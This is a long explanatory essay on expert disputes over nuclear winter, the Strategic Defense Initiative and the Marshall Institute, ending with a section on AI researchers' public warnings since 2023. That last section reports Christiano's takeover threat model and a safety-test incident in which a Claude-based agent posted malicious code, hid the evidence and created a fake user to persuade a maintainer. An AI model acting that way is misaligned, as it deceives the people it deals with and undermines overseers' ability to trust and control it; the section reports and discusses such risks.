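On 31 October 1983, the day the Senate set aside the freeze amendment, scientists opened a two-day conference in Washington to announce that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere. The astronomer Carl Sagan, their best-known spokesman, concluded that governments should give up more than 90 per cent of their nuclear weapons. Later models have mostly predicted less severe cooling, though some predict that it would last longer. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to have this effect.

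### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across many square kilometres, both with its heat and by wrecking buildings and gas lines. Where there is plenty of fuel and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and sends smoke up in a tall central column. Some of the smoke is soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly but lets most of the Earth's heat escape to space. The ground cools, while the sooty air above it warms and rises further.

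How long the cold lasts depends on how high the soot goes. In the lower atmosphere, rain normally washes smoke out within weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly ten kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years.

Crops can fail well before the ground freezes. The 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora lowered average temperatures by about 1°C or less, yet New England had snow in June 1816. Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that cooling of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that cooling of 12 to 15°C would eliminate wheat and maize in the United States.

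### The 1983 study

The idea of nuclear winter came partly from Mars. When the spacecraft Mariner 9 arrived there in 1971, during a global dust storm, Sagan and his colleagues saw that the dust warmed the air and chilled the surface. They tested their calculations on volcanic eruptions, which cool the Earth in a similar way. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would also set fire to forests and cities, and smoke blocks far more sunlight than dust does.

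Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan put these ideas together in *Nuclear winter*, a paper in *Science* usually called TTAPS after their initials. They modelled several dozen wars. In the main one, the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on urban and industrial targets. In *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for *Physics Today*, Levi and Rothman explained how the study estimated the smoke.

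| Where the fires burn | Area (km²) | Fuel burned (kg per m²) | Share that becomes smoke | Share left after rain | Smoke (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 500,000 | 5 | 3.2% | 100% | 80 |
| City centres | 12,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Outer cities | 228,000 | 15 | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |

Each total is the product of the other figures in its row, so errors in those figures compound. Levi and Rothman gave every figure a plausible range and found that the war might produce from 4 to 318 million tonnes of smoke.

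The simple climate model treated the atmosphere over the hemisphere as one column of air, assumed the smoke spread evenly at once, and left out winds and oceans. In the main scenario, land temperatures fell by up to 35°C, to between −20 and −25°C, and took months to recover. The modellers estimated that the oceans' warmth would reduce the drop by about 30 per cent in the middle of continents and 70 per cent near coasts, which implies drops of about 25°C and 10°C.

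The most surprising scenario was a war of only 100 megatons, all exploded over city centres, which caused almost as much cooling as the main scenario. Levi and Rothman found that for this smaller war the study had doubled its estimates of the fuel and of the share of each city that counted as centre, and more than doubled the smoke from each tonne burned. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke from city centres as the main scenario's assumptions would have. Levi and Rothman estimated that the bombs would have had to hit almost every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world.

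### A magazine article before the journal paper

Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts that Sagan chose to announce the results through the popular media in October, before the *Science* paper came out on 23 December. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, Sagan (1983) told readers that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the work and that only "points of detail" remained in dispute. The conference in Washington followed. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes someone involved in the publicity who thought that even the American invasion of Grenada had helped, because reporters there "quickly ran out of news" and needed another subject.

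Almost 100 scientists had reviewed the findings at a closed meeting in Massachusetts in April. But for nearly two months, other scientists could read the conclusions in a magazine and had no published assumptions to check. The *Parade* article also said that the threshold for nuclear winter was "very low", citing the 100-megaton war, and did not mention the special assumptions behind that case. Sagan gave some of those assumptions that winter, in a note to a table in his *Foreign Affairs* article.

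In that article he estimated that between 500 and 2,000 warheads could trigger the catastrophe. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so a 90 per cent cut would have left 1,800, still within the danger range. Getting below 500 would have required a cut of more than 97 per cent. Sagan thought the stakes justified drastic measures because human extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. He put their number at 500 trillion if humanity kept its current size for ten million years.

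He also argued that a large first strike would now be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, since it would take at least 2,200 warheads and the resulting cold would spread to the attacker's country. This was less certain than it sounded, because a first strike would fall mainly on missile silos, where there is much less material to burn than in cities. When the study left out smoke, the dust from such explosions cooled land in the model by at most 7°C.

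Another possible response, instead of large cuts, was to switch to small, accurate warheads that burrowed into the ground before exploding. Sagan acknowledged that these would cause few fires, but he opposed them because they would make a first strike more tempting. That is a reasonable strategic judgement, but it does not follow from atmospheric physics.

### Objections to the science and to Sagan

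Many of the scientific objections concerned what the model left out. Real smoke would be patchy and drift, ocean air would warm the coasts, and changes in the weather might wash smoke out faster or keep it up longer. Edward Teller argued that the uncertainties were too great to say how much cooling would occur, though he did not deny that it was possible. He called Sagan a "propagandizer", according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). The founders of the George C. Marshall Institute, who supported missile defence, also attacked the theory.

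Some of these critics had no wish to defend the arms build-up. George Rathjens, who had fought the Safeguard missile defence system in 1969 and commented on a draft of Sagan's article, called nuclear winter the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a critic's blog post, quotes both him and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". That November, Seitz (1986), in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted Sagan's own words against him: "Apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence".

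The history *The Discovery of Global Warming* says that the scientists announced their results explicitly to promote arms control. But a political aim does not make a calculation wrong, and scientists with very different interests had reached similar results. In 1983 an internal study at Livermore, Teller's own laboratory, found that a full-scale war could cool continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive briefing reposted by Portside (2024). The critics had a stronger case against Sagan's claim that scientists agreed than against the possibility of severe cooling.

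### Milder results

Better models soon predicted less cooling. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, used a three-dimensional model that included the oceans' heat and simulated the smoke's movement. They found that summer temperatures would fall to levels more like autumn's than winter's, and thought human extinction very improbable.

Three-dimensional models also showed how smoke could last longer than the 1983 study had assumed. In one simulation of a July war, the sun heated the smoke until much of it rose above the rain. After 20 days, the amount of smoke left was ten times that of a material that started in equal quantity but did not absorb sunlight.

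The five original authors published an update in 1990. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, report that the improved models of the early 1990s, including the one in this update, gave average cooling over land of 10 to 20°C. That is well below the 1983 figure. But by Sagan's estimate of how much cooling American wheat and maize could survive, most of that range would still have destroyed both crops.

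### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Sagan predicted the effects of a much smaller event, the oil-well fires that Iraqi troops had begun setting in Kuwait. On 22 January he said on the television programme *Nightline* that the effects would be "very similar" to those of the Tambora eruption. Discover (1992) quotes him as adding that for South Asia, crop failure "seems to be in the cards". In a Los Angeles Times article (1991), he warned of spring and summer frosts and pointed out that one freezing night could destroy Asia's rice crop.

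The forecast was wrong. Hobbs and Radke sampled the smoke from aircraft that spring, when the fires were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day (*Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*). *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) reported Hobbs's conclusion that the smoke had neither warmed nor cooled the globe. The physicist S. Fred Singer, who had debated Sagan on *Nightline*, says in an Independent Institute account that rain removed the smoke from the air after a few days.

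The failed prediction is some evidence against nuclear winter, because it shows that a large amount of black smoke does not necessarily lift itself into the stratosphere. But the fires were not a close test, because the wells stood about a kilometre apart and each therefore heated the air far less than a burning city would. Sagan had written that the smoke would not rise as high as Tambora's dust, but he overestimated how far it would spread and how long it would last.

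The Kuwait forecast hurt Sagan more than it hurt the hypothesis. He had publicly predicted something that anyone could observe, and had given a date for it, and newspapers reported that he was mistaken. Rathjens and Emanuel had criticised the theory's presentation years earlier, and the forecast added to that complaint. Research on nuclear winter had almost stopped by 1994, but Scouras and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War and find that nobody had disproved the central claim.

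### Modern models

Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and others revived the subject in 2007. They modelled a war between India and Pakistan with a total yield of little more than one megaton, and found average global cooling of 1.25°C and 10 per cent less rain and snow, lasting for years. For an American-Russian war that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere, they found global cooling of 7 to 8°C. These averages include the oceans, so they cannot be compared directly with the earlier figures for land. The cold also lasted longer than in the 1983 results, and about 4°C of cooling remained after ten years.

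In 2018 a group at Los Alamos simulated the India-Pakistan war with the same climate model that Toon and Robock's group had used, and found no nuclear winter. The results differed because the Los Alamos group assumed less fuel, so no firestorm developed and little soot reached the stratosphere. Robock and Toon replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a densely populated city. A Livermore group then found that smoke rose higher than in earlier studies and caused more cooling than Los Alamos had found, but that the effects did not last as long as Robock's colleagues expected.

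Ross sees a division between university scientists, who find severe cooling, and weapons laboratories, which have an interest in playing it down. The Los Alamos study fits this pattern, but the two Livermore studies do not fit well. The way to settle the dispute is to measure how much fuel modern cities contain and how they burn, whoever pays for the research.

In 2021 Congress ordered a review, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee did no modelling of its own and excluded fallout. According to Ross's summary of the research it examined, studies mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much would reach it.

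The committee found that estimates of how cities burn, what their smoke contains and how much of it rain removes were highly uncertain. These uncertainties add up at each step from explosion to harvest, so it did not put a figure on the cooling or the deaths from any particular war. It also judged many earlier scenarios too large for today's arsenals. It proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists do for global warming. This would show which disagreements come from the models and which from assumptions about fuel and fire.

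### Soviet modellers and Soviet intelligence

In 1983 Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' computing centre in Moscow, ran a three-dimensional simulation in which temperatures fell by 15 to more than 40°C over much of the globe within 40 days. Sagan called the simulation "very crude" but thanked Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations". The US Defense Department thought Soviet work mostly repeated American analysis. Where Soviet modellers used American smoke estimates, their results could support the climate calculations but not those estimates.

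The Soviet government promoted the idea of nuclear winter and officially held that science had adequately proved it. The CIA thought Moscow was using the theory for political purposes abroad. In 1984 the political scientist Leon Goure told Congress that Soviet sources drew only one policy conclusion, that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that the theory had changed Soviet military plans. The American intelligence assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), which drew partly on interviews with a scientist who had defected, conceded that the leaders' private views were unknown.

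In the 2000s Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who had defected, made the stronger claim that the KGB had invented nuclear winter to stop NATO's new missiles. The scientific record makes this very unlikely. Crutzen worked in West Germany and Birks in Colorado, and the American team had been studying Martian dust and volcanoes for years. Livermore's scientists, who had good reason to distrust Soviet propaganda, also found severe cooling. Soviet agents may have helped publicise the idea, but that would not affect whether it is true.

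### Did it change any policy?

Congress held several hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Defense Department to report on it. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985), the Secretary of Defense's reply, covered deterrence, new weapons, missile defence and civil defence. It concluded that the theory only strengthened the case for the existing policy of preventing nuclear war, and warned against relaxing deterrence in the hope that fear of the climatic effects would restrain Moscow.

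Others also used nuclear winter to support views they already held. Sagan thought it weakened the case for missile defence, because even an excellent system might let through 5 per cent of a full attack, which could be enough to cause a nuclear winter. President Reagan called it "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive (2022), and used it to argue for missile defence.

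Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the theory had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s. Ross says that Gorbachev took the theory much more seriously than the Reagan administration did. This is plausible, but Gorbachev had many other reasons to want fewer weapons.

The theory has most clearly influenced countries without nuclear weapons, since it means a distant war could starve them. Ross says the theory was an important part of the case for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly ordered a new study of the effects of nuclear war, due in 2027. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it, and the United States abstained.

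## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the George C. Marshall Institute

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, reopened the argument over missile defence that had died down after the 1972 treaty. Hans Bethe, Richard Garwin and other opponents of the earlier systems again argued that an attacker could defeat a defence more cheaply than the United States could build it. This time some physicists who supported SDI founded the George C. Marshall Institute to answer them.

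### Shooting at missiles from space

Nixon's Safeguard system could have let many warheads through and still protected enough missile silos. Reagan wanted to protect cities, and one warhead can ruin a city, so his supporters proposed several layers of defence. Robert Jastrow, a physicist who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, explained the idea in the magazine *Commentary* in December 1984. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II* (2025) includes his article and the letters it provoked. If each of three layers stops 80 per cent of the warheads that reach it, 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through. The Soviet Union could have launched about 10,000 warheads, so about 80 would still have arrived. The calculation assumes that each layer works equally well however many warheads reach it, but a weak first layer could leave the later ones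 with more targets than they could handle.

The first layer had to hit missiles in the boost phase, the three to five minutes when their engines are burning. The flame makes a missile easy to find then, and all its warheads are still on board. The curve of the Earth hides Soviet missiles from American bases during this phase, so the defence had to attack them from space. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues estimated in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984) that after the boost phase a missile could release as many as 100 empty balloons and hide its warheads in identical ones. Jastrow replied that a laser pulse could tap each balloon and show which ones held warheads, because those would recoil more slowly.

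Edward Teller had urged Reagan to support new defensive weapons when they met in September 1982, but he was one influence among several. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also recommended more work on missile defence, and von Hippel sees the initiative as Reagan's response to the Freeze movement. Teller played a larger part after the speech, when he promoted a particular weapon.

### Teller, Woodruff and the X-ray laser

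The X-ray laser, which the Livermore laboratory was developing under the name Excalibur, was a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin metal fibres. In the microsecond before the explosion destroyed them, the fibres would emit intense beams of X-rays. The device was light enough to launch from a submarine once an attack had begun. Teller preferred this to keeping lasers in orbit, where he thought an enemy could destroy them before attacking.

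In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about Super-Excalibur, a much brighter version that had not yet been tried in a nuclear test. He suggested that one device the size of an executive desk might destroy every Soviet land-based missile.

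Roy Woodruff, who was in charge of Livermore's X-ray laser work, thought Teller's letters to Keyworth and Nitze were too optimistic and drafted corrections to both. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, describes these drafts. Woodruff wanted to tell Keyworth that the agreement was only qualitative and that the laser was not ready for engineering, and to tell Nitze that a weapon like the one Teller described was "not impossible, but very unlikely". Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he send neither correction. Batzel said Keyworth knew that Teller was a "technical optimist", and he did not want Woodruff to discuss budgets with Nitze.

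Woodruff then briefed Nitze for two hours but left nothing in writing. He had no chance to brief the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller. In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed the director of the CIA using test results that Livermore later found to be incorrect. Woodruff resigned his post that October.

GAO found that most of the claims Woodruff objected to resembled Livermore's official statements, including some of his own. Three weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff wrote that two of the three measurements were "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". He had a stronger case against the claims about Super-Excalibur. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the idea that one device could destroy the whole Soviet force. GAO did not try to determine which statements were correct, so its report does not vindicate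 Teller. A congressman demanded that GAO retract the report, but the agency refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

Some officials were sceptical independently of Woodruff. Keyworth (1985), in *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, warned the White House chief of staff about Wood's "rather startling claims" a few hours before Teller met Reagan. He added that a working X-ray laser would be a powerful first-strike weapon, contrary to the spirit of Reagan's programme.

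The public learned of the dispute in October 1987 from an anti-SDI group and from reports such as the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). The Los Angeles Times later covered the Energy Secretary's response to GAO's report in *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. The government abandoned the X-ray laser in the early 1990s without building a weapon.

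### How many satellites?

UCS published its report on SDI in March 1984. Excerpts in The New York Review of Books called a total defence "unattainable" if the Soviet Union exploited the weaknesses of the proposed weapons. Faster boosters could burn out inside the atmosphere, where X-rays could not reach them. Cruise missiles could fly underneath the defence. Nobody could fully test the software before a nuclear war. The report also said that the defence would need thousands of laser satellites, and its detailed calculation gave 2,400.

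So many satellites seemed necessary because most would be out of range when an attack came. A laser with a range of 3,000 kilometres covers about 28 million square kilometres, or one eighteenth of the Earth's surface. If the satellites are spread evenly, keeping 50 within range of a missile field takes roughly 900 in orbit.

UCS overstated this problem. It treated the Soviet missiles as if they were all in one spot, but the silos stretched along an arc of some 5,000 miles, so more satellites would have had targets than it assumed. It also overlooked that a laser beam spreads as it travels, so at half the distance it can destroy a missile in about a quarter of the time. The table shows estimates for a defence against the 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles.

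| Estimate | Laser satellites |
|---|---|
| UCS report, March 1984 | 2,400 |
| UCS testimony to the Senate, April 1984 | 800 |
| UCS book and article, autumn 1984 | 300 |
| Garwin, December 1984, according to Jastrow | 162 |
| Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, April 1984 | 160 |
| Livermore, 1984 | 90 |

Jastrow checked the first figure with a map, a pin and a piece of celluloid, which he turned to imitate the Earth's rotation. He concluded that 200 satellites would certainly be enough. In *Commentary* he also attacked UCS's claim that a particle-beam weapon would need a 40,000-ton accelerator, saying the correct weight was 25 tons. UCS admitted both errors but said that Jastrow's figure left out the weapon's much heavier magnets.

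All these errors made SDI look less practical. Jastrow argued that theorists check a surprising result very carefully but are more easily satisfied with an expected one. He did not accuse the UCS scientists of lying. His explanation is plausible, but it applies equally to Jastrow himself, who had welcomed Reagan's speech and relied on unnamed friends in the defence community.

UCS corrected the errors at a Senate hearing five weeks after publishing the report. Garwin testified only that a change in the design would save "a great deal of weight", and the stenographer missed even that phrase. Jastrow was right that no senator could have learned from this how large the mistake was. But the director of Los Alamos had explained both errors earlier in the hearing, and had also said UCS had "done a service to the country" by raising the issues.

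The mistake helped UCS's opponents for years. Months after the correction, *Science 84*, a popular magazine, was still printing the figure of 2,400. Supporters of SDI called the falling estimates "the Garwin curve", and a chart of them hung on a Pentagon wall, according to *The Politics of Some Scientists*, an article on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly.

### Did the error change the conclusion?

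The correction removed one of UCS's arguments. At Jastrow's price of $1 billion per satellite, 2,400 satellites would have cost $2.4 trillion, but 90 would have cost $90 billion, which the country could have afforded.

UCS replied that the Soviet Union could respond by building more missiles. It imagined 3,000 new ones in one place, with fast boosters that left the defence 40 seconds to fire instead of 150. A Livermore study had calculated that defending against 1,400 missiles in one place would require 120 lasers, so defending against the new force would require 120 × (3,000 ÷ 1,400) × (150 ÷ 40), or about 964. The lasers would cost nearly $1 trillion, while UCS put the cost of the missiles at $50 billion.

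Jastrow objected that the Soviet Union would spread its missiles out, which would cut the number of lasers needed by about two-thirds, to roughly 320. He also estimated that the missiles would cost between $400 billion and $1 trillion, and doubted that the Soviet Union could build such fast boosters before the next century. Which side would have to spend more depended on the price of these missiles, which nobody had built yet. At $320 billion, the lasers would cost more than the missiles by UCS's estimate and less by Jastrow's.

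The correction strengthened UCS's argument that the satellites were easy to attack, because an attacker would need to destroy fewer satellites to disable a fleet of 90 than one of 2,400. Bethe and colleagues pointed out that a satellite travelling the same orbit in the opposite direction could release small pellets, which would hit at 16 kilometres a second and go through 15 centimetres of steel. UCS was right to doubt that SDI could protect cities, even though it had overestimated the number of satellites needed.

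Jastrow asked why the Soviet government was trying so hard to stop SDI if it could defeat the system cheaply. UCS answered that Soviet planners were cautious and would feel obliged to respond even to implausible American plans, at a cost they could not easily afford.

### The research boycott and the 1987 study

In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge to refuse money from SDI. By the following spring about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in twenty leading physics departments. Signing could cost them research grants, so the pledge is good evidence that they were sincere. It is weaker evidence that SDI would fail, because many signers had never worked on weapons and some objected mainly on political grounds. The boycott did not stop the work, most of which went to weapons laboratories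 and defence contractors.

Lowell Wood complained that secrecy rules kept SDI's supporters from answering critics in public, and said the critics lost the argument whenever both sides could discuss classified information. The American Physical Society, the country's main organisation of physicists, made it possible to test this by appointing a panel that had access to secret research and included members from military laboratories. The chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser.

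The panel published its study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) in April 1987. It found that every existing candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Even deciding whether such weapons could work would take at least ten more years of intensive research. The panel did not say they were impossible, and it did not assess defences that used rockets. But its conclusions were much closer to UCS's than to Teller's, which makes it hard to believe that secret information refuted the critics.

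Teller complained that the society had refused to publish the arguments of SDI scientists alongside the study, and said that free speech did not prevail in science. Bloembergen quoted the complaint in *Letters*. Those scientists could still publish elsewhere, as Jastrow and Wood had already done in *Commentary*.

By the end of the decade SDI's managers had shifted from lasers to small orbiting rockets, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed the programme's office and prioritised defences against shorter-range missiles. The critics had given Congress reasons to spend less than Reagan asked for, but the collapse of the Soviet Union probably did more to end the programme. Supporters still think the country gave up too soon. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) credits SDI with "tremendous technological advances" and regrets that the United States has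 no boost-phase defence.

### The George C. Marshall Institute

Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 with William Nierenberg, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Seitz had written the 1946 forecast of the Soviet bomb with Bethe, who now opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative. The three founders were experts organising against other experts, and their scientific reputations made them hard to dismiss.

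The institute distributed reports, books and films in favour of SDI and held training seminars. In 1986, when public television stations were preparing a programme on SDI, its board urged station managers to air other views. According to bleu255's web page *1985 book "How to Make Nuclear Weapons Obsolete" by Robert Jastrow*, which draws on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the board cited the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 rule that required broadcasters to present contrasting opinions on controversial questions. The request was reasonable in this case, because physicists at the weapons laboratories did disagree with UCS. But viewers cannot judge from equal time how many experts hold each view or how good their evidence is.

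As the Cold War ended, the institute turned to climate change. In a 1989 report, its founders attributed much of the 20th century's warming to the Sun and suggested that weaker solar activity might cool the climate in the 21st. The world has since warmed by more than half a degree Celsius, although the Sun has not become brighter. In 1996 Seitz accused scientists of corrupting the peer review of an international climate report by changing a chapter after its approval. The chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, and his colleagues replied that they had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments, as the rules required.

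In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Conway argue that a few physicists repeatedly defended industries from regulation by exaggerating scientific uncertainty. Seitz had earlier run a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. According to the book, the tobacco industry had shown how to exaggerate uncertainty by publicising dissenting experts, demanding balanced coverage and attacking individual researchers. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists' main motive was political, because as lifelong anti-communists they saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism.

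Two of the institute's officers, William O'Keefe and Jeff Kueter, replied in *Clouding the Truth* (2010) that Oreskes and Conway's book attacked distinguished scientists' motives and misrepresented their views. Oreskes and Conway say that Nierenberg used a 1983 National Academy report on climate, whose committee he chaired, to play down the problem. His son Nicolas and two co-authors defended the report, arguing that it reflected the whole committee's view at the time.

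The evidence for the founders' methods is stronger than for their motives, because anyone can read their articles and letters to broadcasters, while historians have to infer why they wrote them. The founders' politics do not explain every position they took, and UCS had political aims too. The Marshall Institute closed in 2015, and the CO2 Coalition, a new group that opposes limits on carbon dioxide emissions, took over its climate work.

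### The 2025 assessment and Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* identifies the order as Executive Order 14186. The plan, later renamed Golden Dome, includes interceptors in space and covers attacks from Russia and China as well as smaller powers. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be working in about three years.

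The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), first released in 2022 and revised that February, examined the much easier task of stopping up to ten missiles from North Korea. One of the study's three leaders works for UCS, but the group also included scientists from Livermore and Los Alamos. The study found that most orbiting interceptors would be out of position at any moment, as most of the lasers would have been in 1984.

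| North Korean attack | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid-fuel missiles burn out sooner, so stopping them takes more interceptors. The figures are for a defense in which every interceptor works and which does not cover Alaska or the northernmost American cities.

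The group estimated that 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. Each additional liquid-fuel missile would therefore require about $10 billion to $18 billion of new interceptors, while the missile itself might cost $20 million. Rockets have become much cheaper since the price estimates the group used were made, but even if the whole system cost a tenth as much, the defender would still spend at least 50 times as much as the attacker.

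The study did not assess Golden Dome or any defence against Russia and China, which the group expected to be much harder. It also did not consider whether an imperfect defence could help deter an attack, which is a better argument for Golden Dome than a promise of complete protection. The group expected American defences to remain weak for the next 15 years even against North Korea's long-range missiles.

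### Telling expert disagreement from organised doubt

Officials and reporters can ask each side for its estimate and the assumptions behind it, then see how each responds when someone finds a mistake. In 1984 UCS's satellite count was 27 times Livermore's. By the end of the year, after both sides had checked the calculation, Garwin's count was less than twice Livermore's. Experts who disagree honestly usually move closer together in this way. It is a bad sign if a group's main argument fails and it finds a new argument for the same conclusion.

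It also helps to check whether the same few people dispute the evidence on several unrelated subjects, and whether specialists in each field take their work seriously. Reporters can then say which view most specialists hold instead of giving two sides equal time. An advocate's funding or politics is a reason to check a claim but not to reject it. For example, S. Fred Singer, whom *Merchants of Doubt* also criticises, was right about the Kuwait oil fires when Carl Sagan was wrong.

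When advocates say secret evidence supports them, officials can ask a mixed panel with security clearances to examine it, as the American Physical Society did. They can also ask the head of the research for a written opinion. Nitze received Teller's claims in writing but heard Woodruff's objections only in a meeting.

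## AI researchers' public warnings since 2023

Since 2023, some of the researchers who built modern artificial intelligence have asked companies and governments to slow its development or regulate it. They fear above all that developers will lose control of systems more capable than people. They have made their case mostly in public, through open letters and lectures, though many also advise governments or work for the companies they worry about.

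### Six statements

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the first large appeal. The table lists it and five later appeals.

| Date | Signers | Request |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
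| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" |
| September 2025 | More than 200 scientists, former heads of state and others | Agree international red lines for AI by the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | More than 100,000 people | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
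| July 2026 | 1,171 employees of leading AI companies | Develop the means to slow AI development if necessary |
| October 2026 | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 400 other scientists | Create an international regulator and make AI security breaches public |

No company paused in 2023, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July. The signers had also asked for safety rules "rigorously audited and overseen by independent outside experts", and that request had more success in the long run.

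In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war". The statement proposed no policy. This allowed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign it alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely, but it left officials without guidance on what to do.

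The 2025 appeals were more specific. One called for red lines, which are things that no AI system or developer should ever do. The October statement addressed superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. Its signers included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, so its authority came from the breadth of its support as well as from expertise.

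In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI company employees wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed it. The employees asked the US to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate one. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) connected the appeal with recent security incidents, and Nichols's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) did the same for the October letter.

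Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The reports summarise the evidence and do not recommend policies. The first described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt useless rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait for proof. It also recorded that experts disagreed widely about how likely people were to lose control of AI.

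### The Hinton Lectures

Hinton hosted three evenings of lectures by Paul Christiano in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

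Christiano reasons from how models are trained. Developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, but it can also earn high ratings by misleading the raters. Training may therefore favour models that are good at getting high scores over models that pursue their developers' goals. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, describes Christiano's main example, which came from a British government safety test earlier that year. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then hid the evidence and created a fake user to persuade the person maintaining the code that the request was reasonable. The incident is good evidence that a model may deceive people to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that a model would seek lasting power or could get it.

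A week after the first lecture, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. This is compatible with his coin-flip estimate. A 10 per cent risk in the first year would have to be followed by about 25 per cent in each of the next two to reach 50 per cent overall, and Christiano said that much of the danger was further off. The coin-flip estimate also assumed development at full speed, so it did not account for governments slowing it down.

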